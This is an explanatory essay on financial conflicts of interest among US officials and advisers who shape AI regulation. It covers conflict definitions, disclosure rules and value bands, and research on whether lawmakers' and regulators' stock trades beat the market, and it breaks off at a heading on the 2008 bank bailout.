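# Financial conflicts of interest among officials and advisers who shape AI regulation

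## What counts as a financial conflict of interest, and who has one in AI policy

An official has a financial conflict of interest when a personal financial stake could improperly influence their judgment in office, whether or not it does. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because government decisions now affect the value of a fairly small group of companies, and some of the people who make or advise on those decisions own part of these companies or work for them. In November 2026, for example, the US administration announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced AI chips through Southeast Asia. Mollman (2026) reported the restrictions in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, a story about the president's September trades, which included shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips.

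### Primary and secondary interests

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, wrote a much-used account of conflicts of interest for doctors. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguishes primary from secondary interests. A primary interest is what the job exists to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the public good for an official. A secondary interest is something else the person might get out of the decision, such as money, promotion or a favour to a friend. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions that tends to give the secondary interest undue weight in judgments about the primary one.

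A committee of the US Institute of Medicine took up Thompson's scheme in 2009. Its National Academies chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that medicine didn't need the new vocabulary because law and public policy had given the term a clear meaning long before. Thompson's version is still more useful for AI policy, because people using it must name the public purpose at stake before they argue about anyone's shares.

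Most secondary interests are legitimate, and the committee did not think money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. Its reason for regulating money first was that rule-makers can count it. Loyalty to old colleagues and strong convictions about the technology also influence judgments about AI, but no disclosure form records them.

The scheme applies differently to government than to medicine. Everyone agrees what a doctor is for, but politicians disagree about what the public interest requires of AI law, so nobody can detect a conflict by checking whether a vote was wrong. A representative who owns AI shares and votes against licensing AI models may sincerely think licensing is a bad idea, and may have bought the shares because of the same optimism about AI.

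### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Official guidance usually divides conflicts further into actual, potential and apparent ones. The standard definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Under the OECD (2003) guidelines, an official has an actual conflict when private interests could improperly influence the official's current duties. Someone who drafts export rules for AI chips and owns shares in a chipmaker has an actual conflict. An education official with the same shares has a potential conflict, which would become actual if the official moved to the export office. A conflict is apparent when it seems to exist but does not, as when the public believes the drafter still owns shares that were sold before the drafter took the post. Slides from the OECD (2026) use the same three categories, with "perceived"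 in place of "apparent".

The National Academies committee objected to distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts. Its first objection was that the distinction encourages people to think a conflict is real only once someone has acted for their own financial gain, which is misconduct and calls for different procedures. It also objected that a loosely defined category of perceived conflicts allows accusations based on uninformed suspicion. The first objection does not apply to the OECD text, under which an actual conflict requires only that an official has interests that could influence them. Like the committee, the OECD treats cases where duty has already been compromised as misconduct, or even corruption.

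Thompson (2015) was more supportive of judging officials by appearances. In *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, the text of a 1991 speech to government ethics officers, he argued that citizens at a distance can judge only the circumstances in which an official acts. If experience shows that such circumstances tend to produce improper acts, he said, citizens may justifiably believe that this official's judgment has been influenced. That conclusion seems too strong, because a pattern across many officials justifies a precaution against all of them without establishing what a particular official did.

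### Why a conflict is a risk and not proof

A conflict of interest lies in an official's situation, not their character, so an honest official can still have one. Officials accused of a conflict tend to answer that they are honest. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest*, which summarises work by Thompson and his Harvard colleague Archon Fung, gives an example from each US party. Allies of Donald Trump said his integrity made the mixing of official and private business in his first term harmless. Hillary Clinton said she had always been honest when critics asked about foreign governments' gifts to her family's foundation. Both answers may be true, but neither removes the conflict.

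According to the National Academies chapter, conflict rules avoid examining motives because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would intrude badly on privacy. Examining the decision itself doesn't help much either, because most people affected by it lack the expertise to judge it, experts may find the fault only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with decent arguments on each side. Joe Biden's pardon of his son shows how hard it is to establish motives. In *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?*, Fung calls it a strong conflict between family and justice but grants that nobody can see inside Biden's mind.

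Conflict-of-interest rules can also be too broad. The Ash Center piece describes an education economist whom the rules barred from working on federal student-loan policy because she still had student debt, as tens of millions of Americans do.

The National Academies committee judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the size of the stake relative to a typical income in the profession, the length and closeness of the tie, and the official's freedom to decide. Harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people a decision affects and how much review it gets. By these criteria, a White House adviser who drafts AI policy in private while holding a large stake in AI start-ups has a far more serious conflict than a House member who owns $5,000 of Nvidia stock and casts one recorded vote among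 435.

### What a conflict is not

People often confuse conflicts of interest with bribery, campaign donations and lobbying, though different laws govern them. Bribery is an exchange, as when a chip exporter pays a licensing officer $20,000 to approve a licence. An officer who owns shares in the exporter has a conflict of interest even if no one offers a bribe. A campaign donation from an AI company's political committee to a senator's re-election campaign may make the senator grateful, but it does not add to her personal wealth. Lobbying is an attempt by outsiders to persuade officials, as when a company's lobbyist asks committee staff to exempt small AI models from a bill. The staff gain nothing by agreeing.

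Insider trading is the crime of misusing important non-public information to trade. The usual political example is from 2020, when senators traded securities after a private briefing on the likely economic effects of the coronavirus. Prosecutors had charged none of them when *The STOCK Act Ten Years Later* (2022) was published. Members of Congress were never exempt from insider-trading law, because the basic antifraud rule covers "any person", according to 2011 testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the law applies to federal officials.

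The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates, as when an AI regulator leaves to join an AI company. The OECD's *Conflict of interest* page counts the transfer of skills as a benefit of such moves, though only nine OECD member countries collect data on how often they happen. The conflict arises before the move, while the official is still making decisions that affect a possible employer. US law therefore requires officials who file public financial reports to tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job.

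### Two separate harms

An official's stake in a regulated company can do harm in two ways. The official can profit by trading on non-public knowledge gained in office (informational advantage), or the stake can change the official's acts or advice (decision bias). *Congressional Securities Trading* (Shill, 2020) treats these as distinct risks of letting lawmakers trade. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, made the same distinction when he spoke to Mollman about the president's portfolio.

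Profiting from inside information and letting a financial interest influence a decision can each occur without the other. Suppose a senator learns at a closed briefing that new limits on chip exports will be announced on Friday. On Wednesday she sells her shares in a chipmaker, and the price drops when the news breaks. She profited from the information but had no influence on the limits.

Suppose a committee chairman bought shares in a company ten years ago, without inside information, and has not traded since. A bill comes before him that would cost the company a tenth of its sales, and he weakens it to protect his shares. A search of trading records for suspicious timing would find nothing, even though his financial interest changed the law.

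The difference also affects which remedies work. Painter told Mollman that outside investment managers may ease the worry about inside information but do nothing about the conflict of interest, because an official who knows what the managers bought can still favour those investments.

### Who shapes AI rules, and what they own

In the United States, members of Congress vote on AI laws, and their staff draft much of the text. The president signs executive orders and picks the heads of agencies, who turn broad laws into specific rules, such as which chips a company may export. White House advisers influence these decisions before they become public. Members of advisory committees recommend standards and tests, and many keep their ordinary jobs while they serve.

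Listed shares are the simplest kind of financial stake, because they have a public price and can be sold in seconds. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sold 100 Nvidia shares in July 2026, according to a *Periodic Transaction Report* filed with the Clerk of the House (2026). An interest in a venture capital fund is harder to value and sell, because the fund holds stakes in private companies that may not go public for years. When Trump chose the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, press reports said Sacks was expected to work part-time and stay with his fund, Craft. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) added that he had launched an AI chat app that year and would not need Senate confirmation.

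Unvested equity is pay that a company has promised but not yet handed over, typically shares that arrive in instalments. The House Ethics Committee's guide for filers (2026) has a separate entry for one common kind, restricted stock units. An official who leaves an AI company but keeps such units gains or loses with its share price and cannot sell them. Officials can also keep smaller ties to a company after selling their stake in it. *Documents Reveal Ties Between Trump Officials and Industries They Regulate* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026) describes the ethics agreement of Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary. Feinberg reported divesting from Cerberus, the private equity firm he founded, but the agreement lets him keep using the firm for tax and accounting services and health coverage.

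A job is a financial stake even for someone who owns no shares. An AI company's employee who sits on an advisory committee depends on the company for a salary. An employee of a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI laws has a similar stake if the group's funding depends on that cause. The OECD guidelines list ties to non-profit organisations among the private interests that can create a conflict. The owner of a firm that audits AI models will also gain if a law makes audits compulsory.

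A spouse's investments can also create a conflict of interest. The spouse of Representative Daniel Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, sold some Nvidia shares in February 2026, according to his report to the Clerk of the House. Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whose spouse had sold at least $50,000 of Nvidia stock, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that she consistently supports more financial transparency for members and their families.

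### What US filings record

Nearly everything the public knows about these holdings comes from two kinds of report. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created the annual report. The law's current text, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, requires officials to list investments worth more than $1,000 at the end of the year, investment income above $200, most debts above $10,000, outside positions and any agreement about a future job. Officials must also report the holdings of a spouse and dependent children, with a narrow exception for assets the official neither knows about nor benefits from. The president's 2025 report, on the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) form, is 847 pages long.

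The STOCK Act added the periodic transaction report, which covers single trades in securities above $1,000. Under the U.S. Code, the report is due 30 days after the official learns of the trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first, though people often mention only the 45-day limit. Meuser's spouse sold on 25 February and he received notice on 9 March, so his deadline was 8 April.

The president, members of Congress and senior executive branch officials all file public financial disclosure reports. Congressional aides generally file if they earn at least $151,661 a year, the 2026 threshold according to the House Ethics Committee. An aide who earns $120,000 and drafts an AI bill usually doesn't file, unless the member has named that aide as the office's designated filer. Advisers whom the government expects to work no more than 60 days in a year normally don't file public reports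 either.

Filers report values in bands. For assets and trades, the lowest band is $1,001 to $15,000, and the next ones end at $50,000, $100,000, $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million, $25 million and $50 million, with an open band above that. An asset worth more than $1 million that a spouse owns alone appears only as "greater than $1,000,000", whatever its exact value.

The bands cause more trouble when someone adds them up. Suppose an official reports four trades in one AI company over a summer:

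| Trade | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, June | $15,001 | $50,000 |
| Purchase, July | $15,001 | $50,000 |
| Purchase, August | $50,001 | $100,000 |
| Sale, September | $100,001 | $250,000 |
| All four together | $180,004 | $450,000 |

The trades could total anywhere from $180,004 to about $450,000. The net amount is even less certain. The purchases come to between $80,003 and $200,000, so after the sale the official may have put in as much as $99,999 of new money or taken out as much as $169,997. The filings therefore do not show whether the official was a net buyer or a net seller. Taking the middle of each range gives a net sale of about $35,000, which is a reasonable estimate, but the official may still have bought more than they sold.

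With larger portfolios, the gap between the lowest and highest possible totals grows to tens of millions of dollars. CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades in the president's accounts from January 2025 to August 2026, worth between $27 million and $97.5 million in total, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026). The true total is unlikely to be near either end, because almost every trade would have to fall near the same edge of its band. Headlines still tend to quote only one end, as "at least" or "up to", so a reader who compares two such figures may be comparing the minimum for one with the maximum for the other.

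A band can also reflect something other than market value. In January 2026 Representative Nancy Pelosi reported to the Clerk of the House that her spouse had used options to buy 5,000 shares of the power company Vistra at $50 each, and listed the purchase in the $100,001 to $250,000 band. The shares cost $250,000, the top of that band. They were presumably worth more on the market, since an option to buy at $50 is worth using only when the market price is higher.

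A House bill, the *Financial Disclosure Modernization Act*, would add bands at the top of the scale for investment income, where a single band now covers everything above $5 million. The U.S. Code already lets filers give the exact amount instead of a band. Liccardo came close to doing so when he noted that his Nvidia sale, in the $15,001 to $50,000 band, was of 100 shares. Readers can use Nvidia's price on 21 July to work out the value to within a few hundred dollars.

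## How well officials' stock trades perform

For more than twenty years, economists have used officials' disclosure filings to test whether their stock trades beat the market. Most of this work covers members of Congress and their publicly traded shares. Studies of trades from the 1980s and 1990s reported large gains. Later studies found that the typical member does no better than an index fund, though a 2025 working paper found very large gains among a handful of party leaders. None of these studies is specifically about AI, but Congress and the agencies now make decisions, such as limits on chip exports, that can move an AI company's share price in a day.

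### How researchers measure performance

A member of Congress whose stocks gain 20% in a year when the market rises 25% has made money but picked stocks badly. Researchers therefore measure how much more an official earned than an ordinary investor would have earned by taking similar risks. This difference is called the abnormal return, or alpha.

Researchers rarely know what an official owned on a given day, so most of them build hypothetical portfolios from the reported trades. A buy portfolio adds each stock on the day the official bought it and holds it for a fixed period, usually a year. A sell portfolio does the same with each stock the official sold. If the official had good information, the stocks bought should beat the market and the stocks sold should trail it. A hedged portfolio holds the stocks bought and bets against the stocks sold, so its return is roughly the buy portfolio's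 return minus the sell portfolio's.

The next step is a regression on the portfolio's monthly returns:

portfolio return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market return − risk-free rate) + other factors + error

The risk-free rate is what Treasury bills pay. Beta (β) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, so a portfolio with a beta of 1.1 tends to gain about 1.1% when the market gains 1%. The other factors account for kinds of stock that rise and fall together. The widely used Fama-French model has one factor for the difference in returns between small and large companies, and another for the difference between shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value and shares that are expensive. The Carhart model adds momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Alpha (α) is the average return left after accounting for all of these, and the error term is the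 random variation in each month's return.

Suppose that in one month Treasury bills pay 0.3% and the market returns 1.5%, and that a senator's purchases and sales both have a beta of 1.1. Without the other factors, the sums are:

| | Stocks bought | Stocks sold |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Return above Treasury bills | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Part due to the market (1.1 × 1.2%) | 1.32% | 1.32% |
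| Left over | +0.38% | −0.42% |

The hedged portfolio gained 0.80 percentage points. If the stocks the senator sold had returned 2.0%, the same as the stocks bought, the hedged gain would have been zero, and the trades would have shown no sign of knowing when to trade. A single month's gain could easily be luck, so researchers average over many months and test whether chance could easily explain the result.

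Researchers combine the trades in one of two ways. A buy-and-hold study compounds each stock's return over a set period, such as a year, subtracts a benchmark's return, and averages the results across trades. A calendar-time study puts all the recent trades into one portfolio and tracks its monthly returns, as in the regression. Buy-and-hold figures are closer to what a patient investor experiences, but a few stocks that triple can raise the average a lot. Buy-and-hold studies can also make the evidence look stronger than it is by counting related trades separately. If a senator buys ten chipmakers in one week and the industry then has a very good year, a simple buy-and-hold count records ten successes, even though the calendar-time portfolio would show them as a single period of high returns.

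### Trades before the STOCK Act

The belief that members of Congress beat the market comes mainly from *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate* (2004). Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues collected about 6,000 trades that senators, their spouses and their dependent children made from 1993 to 1998, and followed each stock for 255 trading days, about a year. The filings gave only value ranges, so the researchers used the midpoint of each range and counted every trade above $250,000 as $250,000.

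Weighted by trade size, the senators' purchases beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month and their sales trailed it by 0.12 points, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points a year. Ziobrowski and colleagues compared this with earlier research, which found that corporate insiders trading their own companies' shares beat the market by about 0.5 points a month and that the average household trailed it by 0.12 points.

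The timing of the trades also looked suspicious. The stocks that senators bought had barely beaten the market in the year before the purchase, then beat it by about 25 percentage points in the year after. The stocks they sold had beaten the market by about 25 percentage points before the sale, but stopped beating it afterward. People copying the senators' trades cannot explain this pattern, because the public did not see the trades until 5 to 17 months later.

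Inside information explains other results less well. Senators with under seven years in office did better than those with more than sixteen, although the powerful committee posts mostly go to senior members. Four senators, Claiborne Pell, John Warner, John Danforth and Barbara Boxer (two from each party), made nearly half of all the trades. To test whether these heavy traders accounted for the result, Ziobrowski and colleagues gave every senator equal weight. They found that the purchases still returned 31.1% a year, against 21.3% for the market, and concluded that trading with an advantage was common among senators.

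*Abnormal returns from the common stock investments of Members of the U.S. House* (Ziobrowski, Boyd and colleagues, 2011), by the same team, examined more than 16,000 trades by about 300 members between 1985 and 2001. The members' purchases beat the market by 0.55 percentage points a month, or about 6% a year.

Eggers and Hainmueller (2013), in *Capitol Losses*, accepted the published numbers but disputed their interpretation. The Senate paper gives eight estimates for the hedged portfolio, using different regressions and different weightings of senators and trades. At most three are statistically significant. The famous 12% is the largest, and it appears only when the biggest traders and trades are weighted most heavily. Other weightings give about half as much, a result that could be due to chance. Eggers and Hainmueller had to estimate the margins of error themselves because the Senate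 paper did not report them and, they say, its authors refused to share their data.

They also criticize the House paper because the stocks that House members sold went on to do just as well as the stocks they bought, so the hedged return was about zero. The 6% figure therefore shows that members preferred stocks that did well, not that they timed their trades well.

If the hedged portfolio is the right test, the objection to the House result seems decisive. The objection to the Senate result is weaker. An estimate of 6% a year with a wide margin of error is poor evidence of an advantage, but it doesn't show that there was none. With only six years of monthly returns, it is hard to detect an effect unless it is huge.

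Eggers and Hainmueller also assembled new data for 2004 to 2008, covering 48,309 trades in 2,581 companies. The median member who owned or traded stocks bought two a year and sold three, while a few heavy traders raised the averages to 18 and 22. Using the same method as the Senate paper, they found no hedged portfolio with a significant positive return in either chamber. The Senate estimate most comparable with the earlier 12% was 0.43% a year, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. That rules out a return close to 12% for those years, but not one of 2% or 3%.

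They then reconstructed what members owned each day, which the earlier studies had not done, by starting from the holdings reported at the end of each year and working backwards through the trades. Annual turnover in the median portfolio was only 23%, so a study of trades misses most of what members own. The average member trailed the market by about 2.8% a year after the Carhart adjustments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 4.9%. A hundred dollars invested like the average member at the start of 2004 would have shrunk to $69 by the end of 2008, compared with $80 in an index fund. Both parties and both chambers trailed the market, as did members of the most powerful committees.

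Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that members of Congress have valuable information but mostly don't trade on it, because a scandal would hurt them more than the profits would help. Members' returns fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if members rarely heard anything precise enough to trade on.

### Trades after the STOCK Act

Since the STOCK Act took effect in 2012, researchers have been able to see trades within weeks. William Belmont, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues at Dartmouth College first studied senators' trades from 2012 to March 2020 and found no general sign of an insider's edge (*U.S. Senators' Stock Picks Do Not Appear to Reflect an Inside Trader's Edge*, 2020). They treated the sales before the coronavirus crash as an exception but did not claim that the sellers had used private information.

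A longer version of the study covered both chambers up to late 2020. Sacerdote summarized the result in a radio interview with Woods and Wong (2024), saying, "On average, they do average." According to Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes* (2022), he told the *New York Times* that nobody can rule out serious insider trading by some members, but that members in general would be better off in index funds.

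Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, extended the record to 2023 and included members' immediate families. On average, the portfolios at best matched the market. Chen and Sacerdote also looked for the reasons behind the trades and found that members tended to own what financial professionals recommended and to trade when small investors on social media were keen to trade.

That second finding is more informative than the poor average alone, because very profitable insider trades and very unprofitable ordinary ones could average out to zero. If professional advice and public enthusiasm account for much of members' trading, secret information can explain less of it. But the study can include only trades that members report, and someone who is breaking the law may not report everything.

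Recent headlines about members beating the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, do not contradict this research. When a few technology companies produce much of the market's gains, anyone who holds a lot of their shares can beat the index without inside information. A factor regression removes some of that effect, but a standard one has no factor for AI shares, so a portfolio full of chipmakers could still show a positive alpha during an AI boom.

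Members of Congress may do better when they bet against companies. *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning* (2026) reports that Molk and Partnoy (2025) found significant abnormal returns on members' short positions, which pay off when a price falls. Sherwood News quoted research that also found members made money on their negative trades but did not do much better than average on their positive ones. This is plausible, since much of what government knows first is bad news for a company, such as an investigation or a new restriction. But the pattern has not held in every period. In the Senate data from the 1990s, purchases did well and sales were unremarkable.

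Faster disclosure also makes officials' skill at picking stocks harder to measure than it was in the 1990s studies, because other investors now read the reports. Using data from 2012 to 2020, University of Arkansas researchers found that companies' shares did better than expected around the date a senator's purchase became public, according to the university's *Study: Stock Purchases by Senators Generate Abnormal Returns for Firms*. If investors push up the price by copying the purchase, some of the senator's apparent skill is an effect of the disclosure.

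Copying House members' trades has been less profitable. *Trading on the Hill*, a study from the University of Gothenburg, covers 5,225 purchases by House members from 2020 to 2024. The shares did significantly worse than expected over the 20 and 40 days after disclosure, and a portfolio that copied the purchases had a negative alpha. The study measures these returns from disclosure, which can come 45 days after the trade. A member who bought an AI company's shares a week before the government announced a large contract could have made the whole profit before the measured period began.

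### Congressional leaders

These averages treat Congress as one group, although the Speaker of the House has access to much more information than a first-term member. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, studied leaders' trades separately, from 1995 to 2021. They defined leaders as the Speaker, the party floor leaders, the whips (who round up votes) and the chairs of the party caucuses. According to Dinerstein's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, 47 people held these posts, and 20 of them traded stocks both before and after their promotion.

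Wei and Zhou matched each leader with an ordinary member of the same party, chamber and sex, and of similar age and length of service. Before promotion, the future leaders and their peers performed about equally, and both groups trailed simple benchmarks. After promotion, the leaders beat their peers by 47 percentage points a year on a buy-and-hold basis, while the peers hardly improved. Calendar-time tests also showed alpha rising for the leaders and staying flat for their peers. Dinerstein reports that, over six months, the leaders improved by as much as 29% on purchases and 24.5% on sales.

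The study compares the same people before and after promotion, so natural talent for investing cannot explain the change. Other causes could still explain it, such as a new leader hiring a better financial adviser or coming from a state whose companies happen to boom in the following years. Wei and Zhou control for company size, profitability and ties to the lawmaker, which partly addresses the second possibility, but they do not match leaders and peers by home state.

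The researchers' summary, *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, divides the evidence on where the gains came from between political power and contacts with companies.

Congressional leaders' trades did much better when their party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. This is consistent with an advantage from running the legislative calendar. When leaders sold a stock, the company was more likely to face hearings, investigations or other regulatory trouble in the following months. Their purchases did not predict such trouble, according to Ma (2025), in *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades*. The same people's sales had not predicted it before they became leaders.

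Companies won more federal contracts in the one to two years after leaders bought their stock, including a larger share of contracts awarded without competition. Sales of stock were not followed by a comparable fall in contracts. After a leader bought a company's stock, the leader's party also became more likely to vote for bills that would help the company and against bills that would harm it.

The contracts and votes are hard to interpret. A leader may have steered business and votes towards a company they owned shares in (decision bias), or may have bought the shares because they already knew which way the contract or vote was going (an informational advantage). Wei and Zhou think the contract pattern looks more like decision bias, given how few companies the leaders invest in. But their data do not show which explanation is right, since someone with an informational advantage would also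 choose a small number of companies.

The evidence on company contacts starts with leaders' returns, which were higher on companies that had donated to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states. Their trades also predicted company news, but mostly the sort that executives know in advance, such as a higher dividend. They did not predict outside shocks such as lawsuits or a competitor's setbacks. This difference is probably the paper's best evidence for private tips, because a generally skilled investor would have no obvious reason to predict dividends well and lawsuits badly. Dinerstein notes, however, that Wei and Zhou do not claim to have proved illegal trading and allow that leaders may profit simply from knowing which laws and regulations are coming.

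### Whether the average and the leaders' gains can both be real

Chen and Sacerdote find that members of Congress are mediocre investors, while Wei and Zhou find that congressional leaders are extraordinary ones. Both findings can be true because leaders are a small share of members. Suppose 200 members trade in a given year, and five of them are leaders. If the five leaders beat the market by 47 points and the other 195 members trail it by 2 points, the average member still trails by about 0.8 points. An average weighted by trade size could look different if the leaders traded in much larger amounts.

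The two studies also cover different years, but both include 2012 to 2021, so the different periods could fully explain the conflicting results only if the leaders' gains came almost entirely before 2012. Wei and Zhou do not interpret their results that way, and argue that disclosure under the STOCK Act has failed to remove the leaders' advantage.

The size of the effect is much harder to believe than its direction. A gain of 47 percentage points a year on top of a 10% market return would turn $100,000 into about $9 million in ten years, and leaders' fortunes do not generally grow that fast. The 47-point figure compares the performance of stocks leaders traded with that of their peers' trades, and leaders' trades may be a small part of what they own.

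A few very successful trades may also account for much of the leaders' outperformance. If nine of ten purchases trail the market by 5 points and the tenth beats it by 515, the ten beat the market by an average of 47 points, although nine were poor choices. Buy-and-hold averages are prone to this because share prices can rise many times over but cannot fall by more than 100%. With only 20 leaders, one or two lucky investors could also affect the result. Dinerstein relays the researchers' reply that the 20 are not a sample, because the study includes every leader who could be compared. That addresses the concern about how they chose the leaders, but it does not rule out luck.

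By contrast, an earlier study by Eggers and Hainmueller found that members in leadership positions trailed the market from 2004 to 2008, much as other members did. Their group included committee leaders as well as party leaders, and they measured whole portfolios, whereas Wei and Zhou measured trades. The results are compatible, because a leader could make a few excellent trades a year while the rest of the portfolio lagged. Still, the earlier finding makes it less likely that leaders in general were getting rich from their trades.

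According to Dinerstein, portfolios that copied leaders' trades only after disclosure also beat expectations, while portfolios that copied House purchases in general fell short. This is another hint that leaders differ from the rest. But more investors copy leaders' trades. Ma mentions that some mimic the trades of Paul Pelosi, the husband of former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and their buying could itself push up the price.

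The finding that ordinary members have no edge is based on tens of thousands of trades over several periods, studied by more than one research team, while the finding about leaders comes from one working paper covering 20 people. Leaders plausibly have some advantage, but the 47-point figure deserves little weight. A typical member's few thousand dollars of Nvidia stock is probably not a sign of inside knowledge, but trades by the people who decide whether an AI bill gets a vote are worth a closer look.

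### Regulators and executive officials

Agency staff are in some ways better placed than legislators to profit from what they learn at work, because an investigator knows that a particular company is in trouble, while a member of Congress may only guess that a bill will pass. The best study of such staff covers the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, including insider trading. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported questionable trades by two enforcement lawyers. From August 2010 the agency required staff to get approval before trading and barred them from trading in companies under investigation.

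Rajgopal and White (2017), in *Stock Trades of SEC Employees*, used a freedom of information request to get records of about 7,000 trades by SEC staff, worth $65 million in total, from August 2009 to December 2011. In the journal version, a hedged portfolio that copied the staff's trades in US stocks earned an abnormal return of about 8.5% a year. Nearly all of that return came from sales, because staff tended to sell before prices fell.

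SEC employees made less than one trade a year each on average, and their abnormal profit came to about $600 per employee per year, around 5% of what corporate insiders make from trading on inside information. A few employees may have made far more than the average, but Rajgopal and White could not check because the records had no names or job titles.

Luck or skill could explain the results. Rajgopal told Emory Business that skilled investors should do well on purchases as well as sales, and that employees tended to sell in the run-up to six enforcement actions. An SEC spokesman, whose comments Fortune (2014) repeated, explained the sales differently, saying that staff had to sell their shares in a company before they could work on an investigation of it. Rajgopal called this policy "bizarre" because it builds the opportunity for insider trading into the agency's rules.

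If the SEC's account is right, some employees avoided losses because an ethics rule required them to sell a company's shares when the agency assigned them to a secret case, before the case became public and the price fell. The same thing could happen at an office that licenses AI chip exports if it told staff to sell a chipmaker's shares on the day they joined a confidential review of that company. Rajgopal and White preferred to bar SEC staff from trading individual stocks at all.

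Trades made in 2020 helped end the careers of three senior officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without any finding of insider trading. The Fed cut interest rates to nearly zero that March and bought bonds on a vast scale, which affected the price of almost every share. In September 2021 the public learned that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made multiple stock trades worth more than $1 million each in 2020, and that Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in real estate investment trusts. Both announced that month that they would leave, though Rosengren cited his health.

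The Fed's vice chair, Richard Clarida, moved between $1 million and $5 million from a bond fund into stock funds on 27 February 2020. The next day the chair, Jerome Powell, signalled that the Fed was ready to support the economy. A corrected filing later showed that Clarida had sold one of those stock funds three days before buying it back. He left the Fed in January 2022, two weeks before his term was due to end.

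The Fed's inspector general cleared Clarida of breaking the law in 2022 and cleared Kaplan and Rosengren in 2024, but criticised how the two presidents' trades looked. By then the Fed had barred its senior officials from buying individual shares and required 45 days' notice of most other trades. A regression could not have settled these cases, because a few trades around one market crash are too few to distinguish knowledge from luck. Clarida's case also involved broad funds, so a search limited to shares in individual companies would have missed it. An official who learned early of a change in chip export policy could likewise buy or sell a fund that holds semiconductor companies.

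In 2022, the Wall Street Journal reviewed the disclosures of a much larger group, about 12,000 senior officials at 50 federal agencies. Between 2016 and 2021, more than 2,600 of them reported investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. More than 60 officials at five agencies traded a company's shares shortly before their departments announced enforcement action against it. With so many officials and enforcement actions, some trades would fall just before an announcement by chance, and the newspaper did not estimate abnormal returns. Its review is better evidence of how common conflicts of interest are in the agencies than of how much officials profit from them.

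### What returns cannot show about decisions

Studies of returns test whether officials know more than other investors, but they are a poor test of whether officials' holdings bias their decisions. Suppose a senator owns $200,000 of shares in an AI company and the price falls by a third. She will look like a bad investor in these studies, but she still has a strong reason to oppose a safety rule that would push the price down further. The average member's mediocre returns therefore do not show that members vote without regard to what they own.

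A biased decision can benefit an official even without producing an abnormal return. If the senator blocks the rule and the price does not move in response, her shares earn the market return. Researchers cannot measure the loss she avoided because they cannot observe what the price would have been under the rule.

High returns are just as ambiguous. A leader's purchase might do well because the leader knew a contract was coming, because the leader helped the company get it, or because the share price rose for an unrelated reason. Detecting bias requires evidence of what the official did, such as voting differently after a purchase, and a reasonable estimate of what they would have done without the shares.

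The studies also cover only listed shares, not venture capital interests, unvested equity in private AI companies or salaries from AI laboratories. These may matter more for AI policy than a few thousand dollars of Nvidia stock.

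## Whether financial stakes change official decisions

Researchers estimate what officials would have done without a financial stake by comparing officials who have one with similar officials who don't. Most of this work concerns votes in Congress on banks and advice to the US government on medicines. Officials with a stake often vote or advise in ways that would benefit them, but researchers have trouble showing that the stake is the reason.

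### Other explanations for the same vote

A senator who owns shares in a chipmaker might vote against a bill to limit chip exports for reasons other than her shares. She may believe in free trade, the chipmaker may employ thousands of people in her state, or its political committee may have donated to her campaign. Researchers can measure ideology, constituents' interests and donations, at least roughly, and adjust for them.

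Explanations that connect the shares to the vote are harder to adjust for. Officials' existing beliefs may lead them to buy the shares. A senator who expects American chips to dominate the world market has a reason both to buy the shares and to oppose the limits. Officials may also learn from owning shares. A shareholder who follows the chipmaker's reports may find out how export licences work and change her mind about the bill.

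Whether selling her shares would change her vote depends on which explanation is right. If she was protecting her wealth, selling would remove her reason for opposing the bill. If she bought the shares out of conviction, she would vote the same way after selling. If she changed her vote because of what she learned as a shareholder, the shares did influence her, though not through any hope of profit, and she would keep that knowledge after selling. The knowledge may also be one-sided, since a company's reports to shareholders mostly present the company's view.

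### The 2008 bank bailout

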